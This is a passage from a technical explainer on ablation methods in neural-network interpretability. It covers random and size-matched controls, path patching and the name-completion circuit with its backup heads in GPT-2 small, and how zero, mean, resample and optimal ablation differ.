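To find out what an arbitrary choice of five heads would have given, Huang next drew 1,000 random sets of five, and another 1,000 sets that excluded the chosen heads but took the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set. The second comparison matters because four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, and a disturbance there passes through the rest of the network.

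| Mean fall in log-probability per head, held-out half (nats) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads (middle 90% of draws) | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Other heads from the same layers (middle 90%) | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

None of the 1,000 random draws matched the five chosen heads in GPT-2 small, so $p = 1/1001$, the smallest value the test can produce. The comparison within layers gave the same $p$. These heads matter more for copying than other heads, and their early position explains little of the difference.

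The 0.412 is an average over five separate ablations, and Huang built the control sets by averaging single-head effects already measured. Nobody removed five heads at once, so the experiment doesn't measure their combined effect. It also doesn't show that these are induction heads, and Huang doesn't claim that they are. Three of the five are in the first layer, where an induction head would have no previous-token head to read from.

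Other experiments remove whole sets of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected five heads for their importance on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Removing them together cut the score by 40.6%, against 6.0% for five random heads. Xu compared each candidate set with only five random sets, so it is risky to express the results in standard deviations. On ordinary text, removing ten heads from OLMo 1B raised the loss by 1.44 nats, 36 standard deviations from the controls. On an artificial repetition task, removing a set of five heads from the same model had a larger effect, 1.85 nats, but this was only 1.8 standard deviations from the controls. Xu points out that the gap between 36 and 1.8 comes mostly from how closely the five controls happened to agree.

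An ablation can also have a larger effect than the controls but lower the loss instead of raising it. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP "experts", Xu found 22 heads that tended to be active together on one type of input. Removing them lowered the loss on that type by 0.65 nats, compared with 0.08 for random sets, so the heads clearly affect the output but made the model's predictions on this text worse.

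### Is the effect specific to copying?

A head that matters for copying might matter for every task. Huang tested this by subtracting each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 nats for the five chosen heads, which means that ablating them also worsened arithmetic, a task the model can't do, by about 0.27 nats. Random sets of heads averaged 0.011 nats, but varied so much that 7.8% of them would be expected to equal or exceed the chosen heads' average ($p = 0.078$).

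Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the advantage over random heads on copying remained, but the difference between the two tasks shrank to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$), compared with 0.492 nats ($p = 0.001$) in DistilGPT2.

For GPT-2 small, this comparison doesn't settle whether these heads serve copying in particular. A high $p$-value means that the test failed to tell them apart from random heads, and arithmetic is an awkward comparison. When the starting probability is 1 in 1,700, a fall measures how a general disturbance affects a bad guess, and there is no obvious reason to count a nat lost there the same as a nat lost on a task the model does well. A second task that GPT-2 small can perform would have been more informative.

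Even if a head passes a specificity test, we still don't know what it computes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The usual evidence is that removing a head does damage, that task information can be decoded from its output, and that restoring the output repairs the damage. Quirke also tested whether moving a head's output into another prompt transfers the computation, as it should if the output carries it. In the cases that went through the full set of controls, the computation did not transfer cleanly.

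### Removing a write, or just disturbing the stream

All these controls compare a head with other heads. But ablating a head both removes the information in its output and shifts the residual stream, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any shift of that size.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separate the effect of a perturbation's size from the effect of its content. MambaVision is an image classifier that mixes attention with Mamba layers, which pass information along a sequence through a running state. The smallest version has six blocks of each kind. If a block writes $c$, and writes $\bar c$ on average, mean ablation adds the perturbation $\delta = \bar c - c$ to the stream. As a control, they add $\delta$ with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but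 is no longer related to what the block computed. They used ten shufflings per block on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and repeated the test with the signs of random entries flipped instead. Any damage the real ablation does beyond the control is due to the content of what the block wrote.

In MambaVision, real ablation reduced accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points across the 12 blocks, and shuffled perturbations reduced it by an amount within a few hundredths of a point of that. Removing one attention block reduced accuracy by 1.13 points, which would have led a standard analysis to name it the most important block in the model, but shuffled perturbations at the same place reduced accuracy by 1.29 points.

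| Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Real ablation | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision, most damaging block | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| MambaVision, last attention block | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| DeiT-Small, first attention layer | 1.36 | 10.11 |
| DeiT-Small, second attention layer | 9.66 | 5.44 |

The same test found clear differences in seven of 12 layers of DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, and in eight of 12 layers of Swin-T, a transformer that processes images in stages of decreasing resolution, as MambaVision does. This shows that the control can detect content. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because intervening on its blocks does little damage. Relative to the damage, the typical content effect was 0.20 in MambaVision, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small.

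The experiment also shows a limitation of log-probability as a measure. Removing MambaVision's last attention block lowers accuracy but on average raises the probability of the correct class. Kousar and Zia attribute such reversals to the model's training, which left it underconfident, so some ablations make it both more confident and less accurate. They add a third measure, the rank of the correct class among all 1,000, which doesn't change when all the logits are scaled by the same positive factor.

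A shuffled vector is an imperfect control for ablation. In DeiT-Small's first layer it did over seven times as much damage as the real ablation, perhaps because shuffling can put large values into entries that are normally small. Flipping signs avoids this, and in MambaVision it gave nearly the same results. Neither control matches the ablation's effect on the normalisation scale. Removing a component's output can shorten the residual stream vector, whereas adding a shuffled vector usually lengthens it slightly because the two are almost at right angles.

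Random vectors make a weaker control. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) studied the errors that sparse autoencoders make when they rebuild GPT-2's activations from a small number of learned features. These errors changed the model's predictions much more than random vectors of equal length did. The difference was much smaller when the random vectors had the same statistical spread as real activations.

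The size of the perturbation matters in language models too. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped one whole block at a time in Pythia-160M and OLMo-2 7B, and also removed only a fraction of each block's write. Perturbation size and block depth together predicted 51% of the variation in the output change in Pythia and 39% in OLMo. Late in Pythia's training, skipping a block changed the output more than it had earlier, but the writes had also grown, from 39% to 59% of the stream's size. Perturbations of equal relative size had slightly less effect than before, so the larger output change doesn't show that the rest of the network had come to depend more on each block.

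The content of MambaVision's attention blocks matters a great deal, but removing one block hardly shows this because the others make up for it. When Kousar and Zia removed all six together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the six separate drops. Shuffled perturbations in all six places lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, or by 7.8 if every block in a stage used the same shuffling, which keeps the perturbations aligned with one another as the real ones are.

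## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small: ablations that find a circuit and its backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to identify every attention head that GPT-2 small uses for one simple task. When they removed the three heads that seemed to matter most, the model compensated, as MambaVision did, and performed almost as well as before.

### The task

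The task is to predict the next word of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", and the main alternative is "John". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names, and measured the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of the sentences, and the right name's average probability was 49%.

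A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 heads together do roughly this.

"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation to remove a head, replacing its output with an average over reference sentences. These sentences had three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". In ordinary task sentences one name always appears twice, so an average over them would still contain the information that a name repeats. Each template had its own average, which kept whatever depends only on grammar. Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant bias.

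### Path patching

Ordinary ablation measures a head's total effect, which combines its direct effect on the answer with its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. The method takes a sending head and a receiver, which is either the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of some later heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a more general form of it in their experiments on induction.

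1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name version, and save every head's write from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sending head its write from the three-name run, and hold every other head at its original write. The MLP layers and normalisations recompute.
3. Save the receiver's new value from this run. With all other heads frozen, the sending head can have changed it only along paths that pass through no other head.
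4. Run the original sentence once more with the saved value in place of the receiver's own, and let everything after it recompute. The change in the logit difference measures how much that connection matters.

When the receiver is the final stream, Wang and colleagues call the result the head's direct effect. The direct effect defined earlier holds every later component fixed. Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers respond to the change, so their result also includes routes from the head through an MLP layer to the output.

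The additive residual stream also allows a narrower intervention. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a version of the same task in a language model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. To change only what layer $i$ passes straight to layer $j$, they edit layer $j$'s input:

$$x_j^{\mathrm{patched}} = x_j - c_i + \tilde c_i,$$

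where $c_i$ is layer $i$'s write in the current run and $\tilde c_i$ is its write on another prompt. All the other layers go on reading the unedited stream. The formula is exact however nonlinear the layers are, because it edits only the sum from which layer $j$ reads.

### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues began at the output and path-patched each head's connection to the final residual stream at the last position. Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so in the ordinary run these two heads reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

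They then measured what the heads were writing with a method close to direct logit attribution, taking the dot product of each head's write with a name's row of the unembedding matrix. They left out the normalisation scale because they had found that approximate corrections for it were complicated and gave similar results. For the first three heads, the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. On average these heads gave the right name an attention weight of 0.59.

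Wang and colleagues also tested whether these heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. For these heads, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers. They call heads 10.7 and 11.10 negative name movers because those heads also attend to names but lower the names' logits.

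Working backward through the circuit, Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. These heads attend from the last position to the second "John", and their output at the last position reduces the name movers' attention to "John". Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

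Such a head could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one signal or both had changed. The results fit a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\mathrm{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\mathrm{name}}.$$

Each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $s_{\mathrm{name}}$ is 0 when the name signal comes from an unrelated name. The position signal affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal. Inverting both signals changed the logit difference to −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

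Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads then identified heads that detect the repeated name. Some attend from the second "John" to the first. Others are induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first "John" with the help of previous-token heads. In this circuit, the induction heads' output mainly marks where the repeated name is, rather than predicting the next token.

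| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record the first "John" at the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
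| Negative name movers | 2 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute mainly when the name movers are missing |

The circuit includes no MLP layers, because Wang and colleagues left them running in every experiment. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model needs those layers as a group.

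### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three tests. For faithfulness, they removed every head outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them, which left 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups or the negative name movers, came closer, within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit contains all the heads that matter.

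The completeness test is harder to pass. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, removing $K$ should have the same result in both, so

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

should be small for every $K$. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. The 13-head circuit already did badly on these. But a greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one at a time so as to widen the gap, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, 87% of the original logit difference. The sets mixed heads of different classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what was missing. On this test the circuit fails.

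The minimality test checks whether each head is needed. For every head, there should be some set $K$ such that removing the head in addition to $K$ changes the logit difference noticeably. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference. To show any effect from head 9.0, for example, Wang and colleagues first had to remove all the name movers and negative name movers. Removing 9.0 then lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. A change in either direction also counts as passing. Head 9.6 is one of the three main name movers, yet removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

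Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict errors. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should cause mistakes. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead. This supports the broad account of the mechanism, though they acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

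### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together to check for copying heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with the three heads removed and found other heads now promoting the right name. They chose eight of these that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

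Even before the removal, these eight heads behave differently from one another. Four resemble the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and makes that name less likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups may result from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets activations to zero, so that a network performs better if it has spares. They did not test this.

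After the ablation, both negative name movers pushed less strongly against the right answer, and head 10.7 began to push towards it. A head that suppresses whichever name earlier heads have promoted has less to suppress once those heads are ablated.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each group contributes to this recovery in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using zero ablation on 96 sentences from a single template. The intact model's logit difference on these sentences was 2.57. The table gives each group's direct logit attribution, calculated with each run's own normalisation scale.

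| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

MLP layers and embeddings supply the rest. By attribution, the name movers account for nearly the whole logit difference, yet removing them lowers it by only 0.28. The backup heads offset 1.11 of the loss, and the heads not labeled "backup" offset slightly more, 1.16, mainly by no longer lowering the total.

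To check that the backups' response supports the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original writes. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it had when the backups could respond. This is about half of what the backups had gained in attribution, presumably because other components also respond to the freezing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components follow a fixed law with or without an ablation, rather than switching on when another head fails, as the word "backup" suggests. They report that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit behave this way.

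### Why single effects need not add up

Two toy functions show how adding up the effects of separate ablations can go wrong. Both have inputs $a = b = 1$, and ablating an input sets it to zero.

| Removed | $\min(a+b,\ 1)$ | $\max(a+b-1,\ 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The first function behaves like a logical OR. Either input is enough, so removing one doesn't change the output, and removing both lowers it by 1. The second behaves like a logical AND, so removing either input or both lowers the output by 1. The effects of removing each input alone add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, while the effect of removing both together is 1 in both cases.

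If $D$ is the drop in output caused by a removal, the interaction between $a$ and $b$ is

$$D(a, b) - D(a) - D(b),$$

which is $+1$ for OR and $-1$ for AND. It also equals the change in one input's effect once the other is gone. Removing $a$ from the OR function costs 0 while $b$ is there and 1 when it isn't.

A network can compute the OR function without any dormant backup, because

$$\min(a+b,\ 1) = a + b - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

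Suppose two heads each write 1 in the direction of the answer, and a later neuron writes −1 when both do. Their attributions are 1, 1 and −1, which sum to the output, 1. Removing the first head stops the neuron from writing, so the output stays at 1 even though the second head writes the same amount as before. The first head therefore has an attribution of 1 but an ablation effect of 0. The model would compute the same function without the neuron if the second head wrote only when the first was missing. GPT-2 small seems to combine the two arrangements. After the name movers are removed, some heads write more in the direction of the answer and others oppose it less.

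The name movers and their backups together behave like the OR function. Gong and colleagues compared the drops in the logit difference from single and joint removals:

| Removed | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does almost twice as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. For random sets of eleven heads, the two amounts are roughly equal.

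Earlier in the circuit, the heads work in series and the AND pattern appears. Vaidyanathan and colleagues resample-ablated pairs of heads, replacing their writes with those from the three-name version of each sentence. Each pair had one S-inhibition head and one duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. All 36 pairs had negative interactions, between −0.004 and −0.503. An S-inhibition head matters less when the heads that supply it with the repeated name's position are already ablated.

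### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Ablating a completely dormant backup head in the intact model changes nothing, so this test can't distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set, here the three name movers. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ranks heads by how much larger the effect is the second time.

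They measure the effect over the whole vocabulary, so they don't need to know the right answer. Let $v_i$ be the change in token $i$'s logit when a head is removed, and $p_i$ the token's probability in the intact model. The size of the effect is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i \left(v_i - \bar v\right)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability, and it ignores any constant added to all the logits. If $S$ is the primary set, the score of head $u$ is

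$$\mathcal{E}\left(v_{u \mid S}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(v_u\right),$$

where $v_{u \mid S}$ is the change from removing $u$ after $S$, and $v_u$ the change from removing $u$ alone. The difference $v_{u \mid S} - v_u$ is the sum of the interactions between $u$ and every subset of $S$. Two ablations per head therefore capture all these interactions together, though not each one separately.

The test was whether this ranking would put Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads above the other 133 heads. The area under the curve (AUC) in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5.

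| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect | 0.941 |
| Growth, with normalisation scales frozen | 0.983 |

Only eight heads are documented backups, so even with an AUC of 0.941, the top of the ranking contains many errors. Four of the eight highest-ranked heads are backups, as are six of the top 20.

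To test whether the growth was a general reaction to damage, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in effect on the logit difference and the overall output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so ranking by growth finds the name movers' backups only when the name movers are removed.

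Removing heads changes how normalisation scales the inputs to later components, which could also have caused some of the growth. When Gong and colleagues held every normalisation scale at its value in the intact run, the backups stood out more clearly, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups lost about a fifth of their apparent growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from roughly zero to below zero.

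The main test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues defined the backups by their effect after the name movers were removed, and this method also measures heads after that removal. Ranking heads by the change in their direct logit attribution, which is even closer to the original definition, gives an AUC of 0.971. To address this, Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing anything. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little in the intact model, and three of them are documented backups. Ranking heads by the growth in their effect identifies those on this list with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablation in the intact model.

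However, a simple measurement on the intact model does nearly as well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers finds the documented backups with an AUC of 0.93. Comparing each head with the name movers can reveal a dormant backup that a score based on one head alone might miss.

Adding heads with high growth scores also makes the circuit more complete. When the name movers were removed, the effect in a circuit without the backups differed from the effect in the whole model by 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth scores to that circuit reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding random heads resulted in a gap of 0.50. Choosing eight heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, reduced the gap further, to 0.18. Only one of those eight was a documented backup, so a circuit can score well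 on completeness, as on faithfulness, with the wrong heads.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues removed four groups of heads from GPT-2 small, each on three kinds of prompt, and tested whether the score predicted how much of the repair depended on each remaining head. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

### Removing a head and restoring it

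One can also restore a head in a broken model instead of removing it from a working one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues run the model on the three-name sentence and insert a single head's write from the original sentence. In the OR function, restoring $a$ when both inputs are missing raises the output from 0 to 1, although removing $a$ when both are present changes nothing. In the AND function, restoring $a$ when both inputs are missing changes nothing, but removing it when both are present lowers the output from 1 to 0.

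The same reversal happens in GPT-2 small. Restoring name mover 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.29. The four backups that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th when Vaidyanathan and colleagues restore each head, and between 15th and 128th when they remove it. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 under removal, but only one does under restoration, because the other eight heads' signal is useless unless the heads that act on it also process the original sentence.

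The gap between removing a head and restoring it is again an interaction, this time between the head and everything else in the stream it writes to. Let $\delta_h$ be the difference between the head's writes on the two sentences, and $\delta_r$ the corresponding difference in the rest of that stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{removal effect} - \text{restoration effect} = \delta_h^{\top} \bar H\, \delta_r,$$

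where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the runs. If everything after the head were linear, $\bar H$ would be zero and the two effects would agree. They also nearly agree when the two sentences produce similar activations.

The choice of comparison sentence therefore affects how additive a network seems to be. When the comparison sentence swapped the two names, the rankings by removal and by restoration had a correlation of 0.919 in GPT-2 small. With three random names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. But swapping the names preserves the repetition, so it misses heads that detect repetition. All four induction heads drop out of the top 26 under the swap, including one that ranks second by removal when three random names are used.

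These experiments also raise doubts about some of the backups. If a head is a backup for the name movers, removing it should lower the logit difference more once they are gone. That holds for head 10.2, whose removal lowers the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers. Removing 11.2 raises it by 0.36 in the intact model and lowers it by 0.24 without the name movers. But for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, the effect of removal changes by at most 0.02. These three look more like weaker name movers that are always active than like backups. The largest change is in head 10.7, a negative name mover. Removing it raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model and lowers it by 0.27 without the name movers.

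Interactions can even make removing more heads less harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' writes at every position with those from the three-name sentence, and averaged over 1,000 sentences:

| Heads removed | Drop in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 | 4.75 |
| The other 118 | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

The drop of 1.44 is much larger than the 0.46 in Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test, which used different replacement values and treated positions differently. Removing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by about its original value of 3.56. This is expected, because every head's output then comes from another sentence, leaving almost no information about which name to prefer. Removing only the circuit lowers the logit difference more, because the remaining 118 heads then favor the wrong name. Those heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the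 circuit is in place and lower it by 1.08 when it is removed.

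## The same components with different replacement values

To remove heads from GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used resample ablation. Their numbers differ partly because these methods take different things out of the residual stream.

### The average and the variation

Let $c(x)$ be a component's write on input $x$, and $\bar c$ its average over a reference dataset. The write then splits into two parts,

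$$c(x) = \bar c + v(x),$$

where $v(x)$ averages to zero over the dataset. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes $v(x)$ and keeps $\bar c$. Resample ablation also keeps $\bar c$, but it puts $v(x')$, the variation from some other input, in place of $v(x)$.

Suppose everything after a head is linear, and the head adds 4 to the logit difference on half the inputs and 2 on the other half. Its average contribution is 3, and its contribution on each input is 1 above or below that.

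| Replacement | Change where the head adds 4 | Change where it adds 2 | Average change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | −2 | −3 | 10 |
| Mean | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 or −2 | 0 or +2 | 0 | 2 |

In general, if the contribution has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average squared change is $m^2 + s^2$ for zero ablation, $s^2$ for mean ablation and $2s^2$ for resampling. Resampling doubles the value for mean ablation because it removes the original variation and also adds unrelated variation of the same size.

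The zeros in the fourth column are misleading. In a linear model, mean ablation has no average effect on a logit difference, however much the component matters, if the test and reference inputs come from the same distribution. To detect the component's effect, one can measure the size of the change on each input, use a loss instead of the logit difference, or compute the replacement mean over inputs from a different distribution. Wang and colleagues took the last approach, using their three-name sentences.

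The split also affects comparisons with direct logit attribution. The head's attribution is 4 or 2, which matches its zero-ablation effect in this linear example. Mean ablation should be compared with the attribution of $c(x) - \bar c$, which is +1 or −1. A head's full attribution will differ from its mean-ablation effect even without self-repair or nonlinearity.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, describe an extreme case of values with a large average and almost no variation. A few entries of the residual stream, at a few token positions such as the first, can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. When the researchers set these entries to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's ability to predict text collapsed. Performance hardly changed when they set the same entries to their average values, or when they zeroed an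 equal number of ordinary entries. So the model needs these large values to work, but they carry almost no information about the particular text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act like bias terms.

A researcher might have concluded from the zero ablation alone that the entries hold vital information about the input, or from the mean ablation alone that they are unimportant.

### Deleting information and inserting it

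Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that the usual objection to zero ablation, that it produces states that did not occur in training, is too broad. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron's value, so almost any replacement produces a combination that was absent from training. Many such combinations are harmless because later layers process the old and new values in the same way.

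Mean ablation can also insert a value that the component never writes. Suppose a component writes +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, and a later layer squares the value, so the output is always 1. Mean ablation inserts 0, and the output drops to 0. Resample ablation inserts +1 or −1, so the output stays at 1.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. The first is deletion, where later layers lose information about the input that they would have used. The second, which they call spoofing, is where the replacement supplies false information. This information may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the information from other components, so that later activations become incoherent.

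A classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart illustrates the difference. With that component's information deleted, the classifier can do no better than giving each label a probability of one half. Its loss, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original prediction, is then $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only if they are the same. Inserting the component's value from the other input instead makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, so the loss is infinite, even though the component carried the same information in both cases.

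Training the network with dropout could make zero a harmless replacement value, because later layers would learn to treat a zero as "no information". But Li and Janson point out that this changes the network under study and encourages redundancy, which makes it harder to say what any one component does.

### Choosing the constant that does least harm

Their own proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the write with whichever constant does the least damage on average. If $M(x)$ is the model's prediction and $M(x, a)$ its prediction with the component's output set to $a$, the constant is

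$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x,a)\big).$$

No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower expected loss than the best constant. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss with the constant $a$ as the replacement. If the replacement $A$ is random but independent of the input, its expected loss is the average of $g(A)$, which can't be lower than the minimum of $g$. This result covers zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation with a randomly chosen input.

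Li and Janson argue that all these methods equally delete all the information the component carries about the input, so any loss above that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing. By this argument, optimal ablation minimizes spoofing but may not eliminate it, since every value a component could take may convey something false about some inputs.

The best constant replacement for a component's write is its mean when the rest of the model is linear, the loss is the squared error, and the linear map applied to the write doesn't depend on the write. Optimal ablation therefore extends mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

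There is no formula for $a^*$ in a real network. Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting the constant repeatedly on small batches of prompts. The search may stop short of the true minimum, so the losses they report are, sampling error aside, upper bounds on it. Some details of the procedure matter:

- For an attention head, they choose the constant in the head's 64-entry result vector, before multiplication by $W_O$. A constant chosen freely in the 768-entry stream could point in directions to which the head can never write.
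- In the single-component tests, each token position has its own constant. Positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt share one, because an average taken where only the longest prompt has a token would give that prompt away.
- They leave the padding token at the start of every prompt alone, even under zero ablation. Its activations are the same for every input, and heads may attend to it when they find nothing else of interest.

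The last choice makes their version of zero ablation milder than one that zeroes every position.

### Results on name completion

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn on the name-completion task, using six kinds of replacement. The paired replacement is the component's output on the same sentence with different random names, and the "paired mean" is the average of that output over such sentences.

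| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with paired replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Paired mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired sentence | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, using a better constant removes about two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. On Li and Janson's account, the removed loss was due to spoofing.

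In the last two rows, optimal and paired replacement give similar losses for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as high under paired replacement. A small number of components must account for most of that gap. The proof also doesn't cover paired replacement, because the replacement depends on the input. It comes from a sentence with the same wording, so it can preserve useful information about the input.

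The methods agree much more closely on the ranking of components than on the size of the loss. Mean ablation overstates the loss about threefold by this measure, but it ranks the components much as paired replacement does. Zero ablation is further from paired replacement on both the size of the loss and the ranking. The choice of method therefore matters less to a researcher who only wants a list of heads to examine than to one who wants to say how much each head contributes.

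The choice of replacement value also affects results when researchers replace everything outside a proposed circuit. Li and Janson treated GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 connections between components and searched for the best circuits of each size. At 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under paired replacement, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resample ablation.

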